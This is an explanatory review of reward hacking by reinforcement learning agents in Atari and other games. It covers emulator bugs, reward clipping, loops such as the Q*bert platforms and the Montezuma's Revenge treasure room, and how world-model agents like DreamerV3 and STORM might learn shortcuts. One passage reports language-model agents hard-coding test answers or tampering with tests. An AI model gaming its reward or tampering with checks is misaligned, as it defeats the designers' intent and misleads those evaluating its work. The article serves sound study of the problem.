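# Reward hacking by model-based reinforcement learning agents in Atari games

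## Score, reward and learned models in Atari games

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Reward hacking occurs when the agent gets high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's intended purpose. In Atari video games the reward is usually the game's score, and agents have found many ways to raise it that have little to do with playing well.

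Some of these agents learn only from the game itself. Others also train a neural network to imitate the game, then practise mostly inside the imitation. A shortcut found by the second kind of agent may work in the real game or only in the network's flawed copy. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how researchers turn a 1970s console into a training environment, because many of the shortcuts result from choices they made in doing so.

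### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes the software on which nearly all of this work runs. The software is a layer on top of an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. At each step, the agent receives a screen frame, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, each with or without the fire button). The environment then advances the game and returns the next frame and a reward, typically the change in score since the previous frame. If the agent shoots something worth 30 points, the reward for that step is 30, but on most steps the reward is 0.

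An episode is one play of the game, from reset to game over. Many games give the player several lives, and the episode normally ends when the last is lost. Some researchers end training episodes at the first lost life instead, which changes how much reward the agent loses by dying. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that, among common software libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium leave this option off by default, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 turn it on. Two papers can therefore both report results on "Atari" for agents trained on different tasks.

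Agents rarely choose a new action on every frame. Under frame skip, the environment repeats each action for several frames, now usually four, so at 60 frames per second the agent makes 15 decisions a second. Most agents also receive their last four observations stacked together, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving.

The console has no source of randomness, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* how much a program can gain from this alone. They ran the Brute, which records the sequences of moves it has tried and replays the best one, with an occasional random change. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, about twice the 3,501 of DQN, a neural-network agent that learns no model of the game. They then added sticky actions, which make the environment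 ignore the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeat the previous one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

According to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the figure of 25% comes from human play-testing and is the highest value at which testers could not detect any lag in the controls. Farama Foundation lists 25% for the versions of the games labelled v0 and v5, and 0% for v4.

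Most research on learned models uses a much shorter test than DQN's designers did. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, gave each agent only 100,000 steps in the real game. At four frames a step, that is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. The older standard was 200 million frames, or about 38 days. The shorter test is now called Atari 100k and covers 26 games.

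In *JEDI*, Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed typical current practice by training five seeds (independent training runs) per game and rescaling the scores so that random play counts as 0 and a human reference player as 1. They note that all the Atari 100k tasks are deterministic. The main test for agents with learned models therefore lacks the randomness that made the Brute fail, and a precisely timed trick that works once from a given position will work every time from there.

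The human reference score is also somewhat questionable. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) put the human world records on the same scale, where the reference score is 100%, and got a median of about 4,400%. An agent that scores 150% is usually called "superhuman" but may still play rather badly.

### Return, discounting and clipping

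What an agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most agents discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ can change which of two plans is worth more to an agent, even when the game stays the same. Suppose an agent can take 10 points now and nothing for the next two steps, or nothing for two steps and then 12 points. Without discounting, the second plan is worth more. With γ = 0.9, the first plan is still worth 10, but the second is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 × 12 = 9.72. With γ = 0.99, the second plan is worth about 11.76, which is again more than the first.

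When an agent makes 15 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away, or a little under seven seconds, counts for 37% of its undiscounted value. A reward a minute away counts for about a hundredth of one percent. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, estimate that such an agent optimises only what happens within about a dozen seconds. Researchers nevertheless report the undiscounted score, so they evaluate the agent on a different quantity from the one it was trained on. Castro therefore asks researchers to state the discount factors for both training and evaluation.

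Scores differ enormously from game to game, which makes it hard to find one set of training settings that suits every game. DQN's designers therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which widens the gap between score and reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can bring 1,600 points, and van Hasselt and colleagues give the value of a pellet as 25. After clipping, each gives a reward of 1, so eating two pellets earns the agent twice as much reward as eating that ghost, even though the ghost adds 32 times as many points to the score as the two pellets together.

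Double DQN, a variant of DQN that also learns no model of the game, treated ghosts as no more valuable than pellets when it trained on clipped rewards. When researchers replaced clipping with an automatic rescaling method, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

Unclipped rewards don't always produce better play and better scores. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent went straight for the mothership, which is worth many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, yet it scored more points. van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the short horizon that γ = 0.99 gives both agents.

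### Agents with and without a learned model

DQN and its relatives are model-free, meaning that they do not predict what the next screen will look like. A model-free agent plays the game, observes which actions led to reward, and shifts its policy (its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes) towards those actions.

A model-based agent makes that prediction with a world model, a network it trains to predict what the game will show, what reward will follow and whether play will continue. The agent can use the world model to plan ahead, or it can train its policy on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of play generated by the world model instead of the game. Most of the agents relevant here train on imagined rollouts.

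Learned models are appealing under Atari 100k because real play is limited, while an agent can generate much more play inside its model. Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, took about 100,000 steps in each real game and 15.2 million inside its world model, or roughly 150 imagined steps for every real one. Its advantage over model-free learning with the same amount of real play became less clear after other researchers tuned a model-free agent called Rainbow for the short test. Each agent then did better than the other in 13 of the 26 games.

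Later agents did better. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced DreamerV2, which it describes as the first agent to reach human-level scores on the long Atari test while learning its behaviour purely inside a world model. Its successor DreamerV3 and the competing agent STORM are now standard points of comparison.

The ratio of imagined to real steps is also the weak point. The policy trains almost entirely in the world model, so an error in the model can shape the policy as much as a true fact about the game. Errors also accumulate over a rollout, because the model bases each prediction on its earlier ones. Kaiser and colleagues therefore kept their imagined rollouts short, typically 50 steps.

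### Where a shortcut can lie

Points in Atari games are a stand-in for what the designers wanted players to do, such as rob banks or clear mazes. They draw human players into these activities, and a human who chases points usually ends up doing them. An agent receives only the points. Machado and colleagues warned that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a person would regard as the main goal.

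The same problem occurs wherever a measure is used in place of the actual goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews evidence that current language-model agents hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or tamper with the tests. Making tests harder to exploit helps, but Rogero finds no solution that keeps working as the models grow more capable.

In Atari games, an agent can find a shortcut in a rule of the game, a bug, a wrapper that researchers added, or an error in its own world model.

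Tennis never forces the player to serve, and a player who never serves never loses a point. Bellemare and colleagues found that a fixed policy of doing nothing outscored all their model-free learners in this game. An agent can also exploit the rules of Bank Heist, where bonuses reappear when the player changes level. Toromanoff and colleagues report that a model-free agent learned to collect the same bonus again and again until time ran out.

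Bugs are unintended flaws in the game's or emulator's code. According to Machado and colleagues, a perfectly timed sequence of actions can exploit a bug in Q\*bert. Sticky actions make that timing unreliable. Starting each episode from a random position does not prevent the exploit, because the game is still deterministic after that.

A wrapper is code that sits between the game and the agent, such as frame skip, reward clipping or ending an episode when a life is lost. Wrappers can create shortcuts that are not in the original game. In Bowling, a perfect run of strikes gives a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking the pins down one by one gives 1 each time. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their model-free agent learned to avoid strikes and spares, so it got a high training reward but bowled terribly.

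Researchers also alter the games more deeply. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) modified four Atari games, including Bank Heist, to see how DreamerV3 and STORM cope with uncertainty. In one version of Breakout, the ball has a 15% chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it. Any such change can create a way to score that neither the game's author nor the researchers had in mind.

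Shortcuts through rules, bugs and wrappers are all game exploits, because the environment in which the agent plays actually gives the reward. With an error in the world model, the reward may exist only in the network's predictions. Model exploitation means that the agent prefers one behaviour to another because its learned model predicts more reward for it, even though that behaviour earns less in the real game.

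In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the finished world models of five agents and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. They then tested the new policies in real Pong, where scores range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best). STORM's original policy had averaged 18.7, but its new one scored −21.0 in every test game. DreamerV3's score fell from −5.5 to −20.9. In the play generated by the world models, balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air.

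The Pong figures come from one training run per agent, but four of the agents showed the same drop in at least 22 of the 26 Atari 100k games. This is good evidence that the world models are poor simulators. It is weaker evidence of model exploitation, because a low score in the real game could mean either that the policy pursued false rewards or that it learned nothing useful.

Calling a behaviour reward hacking assumes that somebody knows what the designer wanted, and designers seldom write that down. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the same process of optimisation produces both exploits and brilliant ideas. Its best-known example of a brilliant idea is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move broke so many conventions that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. It is easy to judge because winning is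 the whole aim of Go and the move helped AlphaGo win. An Atari score does not settle so easily whether a behaviour is an exploit, because the game's developer, the benchmark's builders and the researcher who added a wrapper may each have wanted something different, and often the score is all that any of them specified.

Skilful play can be hard to distinguish from exploiting a test. In Boxing, Barsainyan and colleagues hid part of the screen to test how their two model-based agents would manage without full information. The agents kept the opponent in the part of the ring that was still visible. The researchers call this adaptive behaviour, and it is a reasonable way to box, but it also avoided the handicap that the test was meant to impose.

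## Loopholes in the games and the emulator

Some shortcuts in Atari games come from the program that runs the game. An agent can use them without a learned model if it has enough luck or persistence to reach the place where they work. None of the agents that found the loopholes described here had a world model. Most of the findings date from 2018 and 2019, so the agents are outdated, but researchers still train on the same games with the same bugs.

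### The blinking platforms of Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and finishes a level by changing the colour of every platform. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) produced agents for Q\*bert and seven other games using an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that improves a policy through random variation and selection. In each round, their program made 798 copies of a neural network, added random noise to each copy's 1.7 million parameters and let every copy play one episode. It then combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into the network for the next round, giving more weight to the better ones. Agents produced this way do not learn a model of the game.

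One evolved agent completed the first level and then began to jump from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The platforms started to blink and the agent's score rose quickly, but the game did not advance to the second level as it should have. The agent had collected close to a million points by the time it reached the researchers' limit of 25,000 steps per episode. The researchers did not know why the game behaved like this.

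The trick failed in 22 of the 30 episodes the researchers used to test the finished network, and those episodes ended with low scores. The network was the same in every episode and always took the action it rated highest, so its choices involved no chance. Only the starting conditions differed, because each episode began with a random wait of up to 30 steps. The length of that wait could therefore determine whether the agent got an ordinary score or nearly a million points.

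The average over the 30 episodes was about 263,000 points, with a standard deviation of 433,000. Eight scores of almost a million and 22 low ones would produce roughly these figures, so probably no episode scored close to the average. The median would have been just as misleading, because it would have shown no sign of the bug. The other two training runs in Q\*bert averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

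The exploit failed in 22 of 30 attempts but scored nearly 16 times the average of the next-best run, so it is still a good strategy for an agent that maximises its average score. The training method also doesn't detect how unreliable the exploit is, because each candidate network plays only one episode before selection. A network that triggers the bug in that episode goes to the top of the ranking whether or not it could do so again.

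### Endless games and score counters that start again

Other faults don't help the agent but do spoil its training or its recorded score. Toromanoff and colleagues found several in 2019, when they trained Rainbow, a model-free agent, on 61 Atari games. Researchers had usually stopped each episode after 5 or 30 minutes of play. Without that limit, BattleZone consistently got stuck in a state where the game never ended, and Yar's Revenge sometimes did the same. Even 20 hours of random actions produced neither a reward nor a game over. The team attributed this to an emulator bug and warned that a single occurrence could ruin a whole training run.

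A game can also stall when it is working correctly. In Breakout and many other games, the player has to press a particular button, usually the fire button, to start, and an agent that hasn't learned this may wait for a long time. Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a rule that ends both kinds of stall by stopping an episode after five minutes without reward, however long the agent has been playing.

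The objection to fixed limits on episode length is reasonable. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a trained agent never dies, the score depends mostly on how long the researchers let it play, and is about six times higher after 30 minutes than after five. The same is true of any loophole that gives points at a steady rate. The million points in Q\*bert depended as much on the 25,000-step limit as on the bug.

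In Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, the score counter rolls over to zero at one million. Because the reward is the change in score, the rollover produces a large negative reward. For example, if an agent with 999,900 points earns another 200, the counter shows 100 and the reward for that step is 100 − 999,900 = −999,800.

Rainbow's scores in Asterix climbed to a million and then collapsed to seemingly random values between zero and a million. The agent was playing almost perfectly and passing a million many times before it died, but the counter rolled over each time, so the final score was only what the counter showed at the end. On such a counter, an agent that reaches 900,000 points appears to beat one that reaches 1,100,000. Toromanoff and colleagues found no genuine reward below −1,000 in any of the 61 games, so they recommend ignoring any loss on the scale of a rollover.

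Reward clipping should affect what an agent learns from the rollover. Rainbow trained on clipped rewards, so losing a million points counted no more than a single ordinary reward, and the agent had little reason to avoid the rollover. An agent trained on the raw score would have a strong incentive to stop just short of a million.

The rollover also affects Montezuma's Revenge. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search program of the same name scored more than 18 million points in its best run, enough to roll over a one-million-point counter 18 times. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the same method, describes a patch that removes the limit in this game. Without the patch, the rollover can make a very high score appear low. Go-Explore also found a bug in the game that inflates scores.

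### Gems and keys in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer moves through rooms, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018). Standard model-free agents had scored 2,500 points at most and had never finished the first level, even after as many as 22 billion frames of play. They could not have exploited the bug that Go-Explore found, because it is in the last room of the level.

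Go-Explore explores Montezuma's Revenge by keeping an archive of the places it has visited. It picks one, restores the emulator to that exact moment, takes random actions from there and adds any new places it finds. This phase uses no neural network or learned model. Each level ends in a treasure room, and the game normally moves the player on to the next level after a while. Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that keeps the player in the treasure room indefinitely, a bug that players call the "treasure room curse". Gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing, so the score rises as long as the player keeps collecting them.

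Of 100 runs, 57 finished the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. Such routes are likely because Go-Explore replaces the archived route to a place whenever it finds a higher-scoring one, and in the treasure room one more gem always gives a higher-scoring route to the same spot. Ecoffet and colleagues filtered these routes out before they trained a policy on Go-Explore's discoveries.

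At least one program besides Go-Explore has found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) describes a model-free agent, trained partly on recordings of expert play, that occasionally exploited an "unreported bug" and scored as many as 804,900 points. The researchers left those episodes out of the agent's average score.

A key that reappears is less clearly a bug. Salimans and Chen trained a model-free agent using one human demonstration that had scored 71,500 points. The agent first practised only the end of the demonstration, then started from earlier and earlier moments until it could play from the beginning. In a game where it scored 74,500 points, a key reappeared because enough time had passed, and the agent used it to take a different route from the human player's. Salimans and Chen had not known that this could happen.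 They call it a feature of the game, but OpenAI called it "a flaw in the emulator" in the notes published with the code.

The key does not seem to have earned that agent its higher score, which Salimans and Chen attribute to extra diamonds. Later agents made more use of the key. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) report that some of their best policies go back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key returns, which saves a trip to distant rooms for other keys. This sometimes completes levels faster, though it can look like a pointless loop.

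Mhammedi and Cohan also consider the returning key a feature, and they have a good argument. Some levels require the first room's key several times, so a player may have to wait for it. On that view, waiting for the key is not reward hacking, because it helps the agent get through the game.

An agent can exploit the same key by combining it with a bug that Mhammedi and Cohan discovered. Their exploration program runs many copies of the game in parallel and uses no world model. In the middle room of each level, the player can jump from a rope towards a platform where a skull rolls back and forth. If the player touches the platform while carrying a key, the player loses the key and gains points. The player can then return to the first room, wait for a new key and repeat this indefinitely without leaving the level.

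The program is especially vulnerable to a loop like this. At regular intervals, it picks the copy of the game with the most reward so far and restarts any failed copies from that copy's position. It considers how unfamiliar a position is only to break ties, so it will pick a copy that keeps earning reward from keys over one that is exploring new rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan added a check that runs whenever a copy receives a reward. If the image shows the middle room and a jump from the rope, the program treats that copy as dead. To deal with the treasure room curse, they discard any test episode with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points.

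Each of these filters targets one bug that somebody has already noticed. Researchers had used Montezuma's Revenge to test exploration for about ten years before anyone documented the bug in the middle room.

### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

An agent can also neglect the goal of a game without finding a bug. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive, but she also scores points for punching monkeys. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that model-free agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and fight. These agents got fairly high scores but did not complete the level.

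Delfosse and colleagues blame the scoring, because punching monkeys earns more in total than climbing up to the joey. They added a reward based on the distance between mother and joey. Agents reached a level-completion score of 100% when they were trained with this extra reward and without the input information that the researchers considered irrelevant.

Toromanoff and colleagues had seen much the same behaviour in their own model-free agents, but they attributed it to poor exploration. They say the agent finds easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the next one. Reward clipping may make this worse, because even a large bonus for changing level would count no more than a punch.

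The two explanations call for different remedies. If punching is the best way to score, a more capable agent will punch even more, and the researchers have to change the reward. If climbing scores more in the long run, an agent that explores more thoroughly should discover this by itself. The distance reward would help in both cases, so its success does not show which explanation is correct.

Removing the points for punching monkeys in Kangaroo would better test whether those points keep agents from climbing. If an agent still failed to climb, the points could not be the reason.

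Toromanoff and colleagues found similar loops in Elevator Action, Krull, Tutankham and Bank Heist. They consider all of them poor strategies even for maximizing score, because the agent quickly finds a small, steady source of reward and spends the rest of its training on it. One agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved used a more elaborate routine in Alien. It picked up an item that makes the player invincible, went to the place where enemies enter the game and killed them as they appeared, but it could not tell when the invincibility had run out.

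Some shortcuts do not show up in the score. In Pong, the program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, and their heights are more than 99% correlated. Delfosse and colleagues found that an agent could play well by watching the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. When they made the opponent invisible, agents that had played well fell to the level of random play. The agents' success depended on a quirk of the opponent's programming, but this is not reward hacking, because they did win at ordinary Pong.

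### Cases from other games

*AI Finds A Way*, the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, contains 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, including 16 that researchers recounted first-hand for the collection. The reward hacking cases fall into two groups. In some, the reward is flawed, and the remedy is to change what the agent is rewarded for. The others involve a gap or bug in the environment that needs repair. By this scheme, the monkeys in Kangaroo point to a flawed reward, while the treasure room curse is a fault in the environment.

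Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and their best-known case shows why. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. A model-free agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. The problem came from the combination of points for hitting targets and targets that reappeared.

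Researchers training teams of model-free agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II found a loophole between the game and the software they had built around it. The agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently on their behalf. Rising rewards had suggested that training was going well, and the researchers discovered the problem when they watched the battles. They fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary of that area. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classified the case as a flawed reward if the team had penalised the agents for leaving.

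In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, researchers set a model-free agent the task of finding a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. They gave it extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The agent passed the success check in 40% of its attempts, far more often than earlier agents, without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations, so the monsters around it appeared to change at every step. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it.

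Earlier agents had trained on the same task without finding this trick. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led their agent to explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game, much as Go-Explore found a treasure room that standard agents had never reached.

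## How a world-model agent learns a shortcut

An agent with a world model must first come across a trick in real play, but it can then rehearse the trick thousands of times in imagined rollouts. The agents that found the loopholes in Q\*bert, Montezuma's Revenge and Kangaroo could practise a trick only in the real game. DreamerV3 and STORM, the two agents that Barsainyan and colleagues trained on a modified Bank Heist, both learn from imagined rollouts.

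### The training loop of DreamerV3

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3 as three neural networks. The world model predicts what follows from an action, the critic estimates how much reward a situation will lead to, and the actor, which is the agent's policy, chooses the actions. All three networks train while the agent plays. The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, keeps this design.

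The loop begins with the agent playing the real game, sampling each action from the actor's probabilities without searching ahead. These probabilities are a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform distribution, so in a game with 18 actions, every action has a probability of at least 1 in 1,800, even if the network gives it almost none.

The agent stores each screen, action and reward in a replay buffer, along with a flag for whether play continued. The buffer can hold five million steps, so it keeps every step of a 100,000-step test.

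To train the world model, the agent draws 16 sequences of 64 steps from the buffer, mostly at random. On Atari 100k, it trains on 128 stored steps for every new one, so it uses each step 128 times on average.

The world model's encoder compresses each screen into a short code. A recurrent network keeps a memory, which it updates at each step using the previous code and action. The dynamics predictor predicts the next code from this memory alone. Three other parts use both the memory and the code. One reconstructs the screen, one predicts the reward, and the third, the continuation predictor, estimates the probability that play continues.

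Training reduces the weighted sum of three losses:

- The prediction loss measures errors in the reconstructed screen, the reward and the continuation flag. Its weight is 1.
- The dynamics loss measures how far the predicted code is from the one the encoder produced from the real screen, and it adjusts the prediction. Its weight is also 1.
- The representation loss measures the same distance but adjusts the encoder, so that its codes become easier to predict. Its weight is only 0.1.

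Once the two codes are close enough, the dynamics and representation losses stop having any effect, and training concentrates on the prediction loss.

The agent then generates imagined rollouts, each starting from a stored step. The actor picks an action using the memory and the code, without needing a picture. The recurrent network then updates its memory, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next code. The other predictors supply a reward and a probability that play continues. Hafner and colleagues list a rollout length of 15 steps in their settings, about one second of Atari play, though their text gives 16.

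The critic and the actor train on these rollouts. The critic learns to predict the return from each imagined situation. The actor makes an action more likely if its return was higher than the critic predicted, and less likely if it was lower. A small bonus for varied choices keeps the actor from settling on one action too early. The agent then plays the real game again with the updated actor, and the loop repeats.

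Where DQN clips rewards, DreamerV3 divides large returns by their typical spread, which preserves their proportions. A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man therefore still counts for many times as much as a pellet, and the agent keeps its full incentive to take a shortcut with a large reward.

### The return in an imagined rollout

The number that the actor tries to increase is the imagined return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

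- Rₜ is the return from step t of the rollout onwards.
- rₜ is the reward that the world model predicts for that step.
- γ is the discount factor, which DreamerV3 sets to 0.997.
- cₜ is the output of the continuation predictor, from 0 (play has ended) to 1 (play certainly goes on).
- vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate of the return from the next step.
- Rₜ₊₁ is the same return calculated one step later in the rollout.
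- λ (lambda) sets the balance between the critic's estimate and the rest of the rollout. DreamerV3 sets it to 0.95.

The agent works backwards from the end of the rollout, where the return is simply the critic's estimate. (Hafner and colleagues print vₜ in place of vₜ₊₁, but vₜ₊₁ is the usual form.)

Suppose the predicted reward is 0, the critic's estimate for the next step is 100, and the rest of the rollout gives 120. If the continuation predictor gives a probability of 1, the return is 0.997 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 120), or about 118.6. If it gives one half, the return drops to 59.3, and if it gives 0, the return is 0 because nothing after this step counts. An error in cₜ can therefore make a fatal action look much better or worse than it is.

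λ determines how a reward reaches the actor. With λ = 0.95, a reward ten steps into a rollout gets about 60% of its weight (0.95^10) directly from the reward predictor. The other 40% comes through the critic, if the critic has learned to predict the reward. A reward beyond the end of the rollout reaches the actor only through the critic.

DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, so a reward a minute away still counts for about 7% of its value, compared with about 0.01% for an agent that uses 0.99. Hafner and colleagues express this as a discount horizon of 333 steps, or 22 seconds of play.

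In the current DreamerV3, the critic trains on both imagined sequences and stored sequences of real play, with less weight on the real ones. In the original version, it trained only on imagined sequences. For their Bank Heist agent, Barsainyan and colleagues used *dreamerv3 torch*, an independent version of the code that now carries a notice that it predates major updates to DreamerV3. Their agent's critic therefore probably learned about real rewards only through the reward predictor.

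### Where STORM differs

*STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same loop and the same actor and critic training, but changes the world model and therefore the information that reaches the policy.

STORM replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, which takes a list of past steps as input and learns which of them matter for the next prediction. Each entry in the list combines a screen's code with the action the agent took. *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023) had already used a transformer in this role. It also fed the transformer the rewards, which gives the model a direct record of what has already earned reward.

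DreamerV3's image encoder receives the current screen and the memory of earlier ones, while STORM's receives only the current screen. STORM's code can therefore represent only what that screen shows, and all information about earlier screens has to come from the transformer.

In both agents, the policy receives the code and the hidden state of the sequence model (a recurrent network in DreamerV3, a transformer in STORM). During real play, STORM's transformer covers only the last 16 steps, or about a second, while DreamerV3's recurrent network can in principle retain information from the start of the episode. Without the hidden state, STORM's policy did worse in Ms. Pac-Man but about equally well in Pong and Kung Fu Master, so the history matters more in some games than in others.

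STORM's settings also discount distant rewards much more heavily than DreamerV3's. Its rollouts are about as long, at 16 steps, but its discount factor is 0.985, so a reward ten seconds away keeps 10% of its value, compared with 64% for DreamerV3. STORM's training data also mark every lost life as the end of play, even though the game continues.

STORM relies heavily on imagined experience. After each step in the real game, it generates 1,024 rollouts of 16 steps each, or 16,384 imagined steps for every real one. The ratio for SimPLe, an earlier agent by Kaiser and colleagues, was about 150 to one.

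Any difference between the two agents may be due as much to the code version or chance as to these design choices, since their ranking in ordinary Bank Heist reversed between two studies. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024) reports 752 points for DreamerV3 and 375 for STORM, both from the researchers' own reproductions. Lu and colleagues also reproduced both agents and got 145.5 for DreamerV3 and 852.5 for STORM, with one training run each.

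### From one accident to a habit

In a hypothetical game, a room refills with treasure whenever the player leaves through a door and comes back. Early in training, DreamerV3 leaves and returns by accident and collects the same treasure twice. It stores the episode in its replay buffer like any other.

The outcome depends partly on when the accident happened, because the agent has more chances to resample early steps than late ones. If it samples its buffer evenly, it should draw a step collected at time n about 128 × ln(100,000/n) times by the end of training. That is about 295 times for a crossing at step 10,000 and about 13 times for one at step 90,000.

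Each time, the world model trains to predict that the door leads to a full room and that the treasure brings a reward. Once it predicts this, the actor can practise in imagined rollouts. If one rollout starts from each replayed step, about 4,400 will begin within the 15 steps before the early crossing. In some, the actor will turn round sooner than it did in the real game or take another path to the door, and the actions that bring more imagined reward become more likely. The agent could turn a single accident into a routine without crossing again in the real game.

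When the agent next plays for real, it uses the door more often. The buffer fills with crossings, the world model becomes more accurate around the door, and more rollouts begin there. If the room refilled only in the model's predictions, the new data would contradict them, and the habit should fade. But a game exploit also works in real play, so the new data confirm it every time.

This account follows from how the algorithm works. No experiment described here tracks a single shortcut through all these stages, but researchers have measured some of the links between them. Hafner and colleagues found that training DreamerV3 more per real step reduced how much real play it needed, although they tested this in a survival game and a 3D task, not in Atari.

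Evidence also suggests that imagined practice alone can teach an agent to score in Bank Heist. Lu and colleagues trained a new policy entirely inside the frozen world model of TWISTER, a 2025 agent that, like STORM, uses a transformer. The new policy averaged 1,163.5 points in the real game, close to the original agent's 1,222.5. A policy trained the same way in STORM's world model scored 0, although STORM itself had scored 852.5.

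Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to play well from such a poor world model because the model may only need to generate variations on what the agent has recently done, while fresh data keep it accurate around the current policy. They tested this in Pong by freezing the world model at the end of normal training and continuing the rest of the training loop for half as long again. DreamerV3 finished with a score of −21.0, compared with 1.0 when its model kept training. STORM's score barely changed, and Simulus did better with the frozen model. Fresh data seem essential for some agents but not for others.

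### Where a shortcut can get lost

The agent may never find the shortcut by accident. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the player has to press "up" about 70 times in a row to earn the first reward, and STORM scored 0. After its designers added a single recording of a DQN agent's 27-point game to the buffer, STORM averaged 34. Crossing the road is the purpose of Freeway, not a shortcut, but an agent would have the same difficulty finding any shortcut that needs a long, exact sequence of actions.

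Even if the event is in the buffer, the world model may fail to reproduce it. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on learning to reconstruct what it observes, and much less on learning to predict rewards and values. A small object adds little to the reconstruction error, however important it is to the game. When Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors around the ball in Pong, policies trained inside four of five world models scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher in the real game, while those trained inside the fifth, STORM, did not improve. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the same test, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

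World models may also miss rare events. One of Barsainyan and colleagues' versions of Bank Heist teleports the robber to another city with a probability of 0.001. The researchers repeated one action for 1,000 steps in this version and in the ordinary game. With teleports, the variance of the real states was about 300 higher, but the variance of the two agents' predictions rose by only 0.005 and 0.012. The researchers conclude that both world models badly underestimate the randomness.

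It is unclear how much weight this result deserves. A run of 1,000 steps contains about one teleport on average. If the predictions covered only one step, even a perfect model would give a teleport a 0.1% chance at each step, so its predictions would vary far less than the states visited over the whole run.

A shortcut also differs from a random teleport because it follows from the agent's own actions, so the model can in principle learn to predict it reliably. This is harder when success depends on exact timing or on something the screen does not show, as it may have with the blinking platforms in Q\*bert. Suppose a trick earns 1,000 points one time in four and the model cannot predict when. The reward predictor should then settle near 250, the correct long-run average. The agent may therefore still pursue the trick, but it cannot use imagined practice to learn when the trick works.

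The reward may also come too late to appear in the same rollout as the actions that lead to it. A rollout lasts about a second, so the actor can learn about a reward ten seconds away only through the critic's value estimates. From rollouts that start just before the reward, the critic learns that those situations are valuable. Rollouts that end in those situations then use the critic's estimate, which raises the value of the second before, and so on. A reward ten seconds away needs about ten of these stages, and an error in any of them can weaken the signal.

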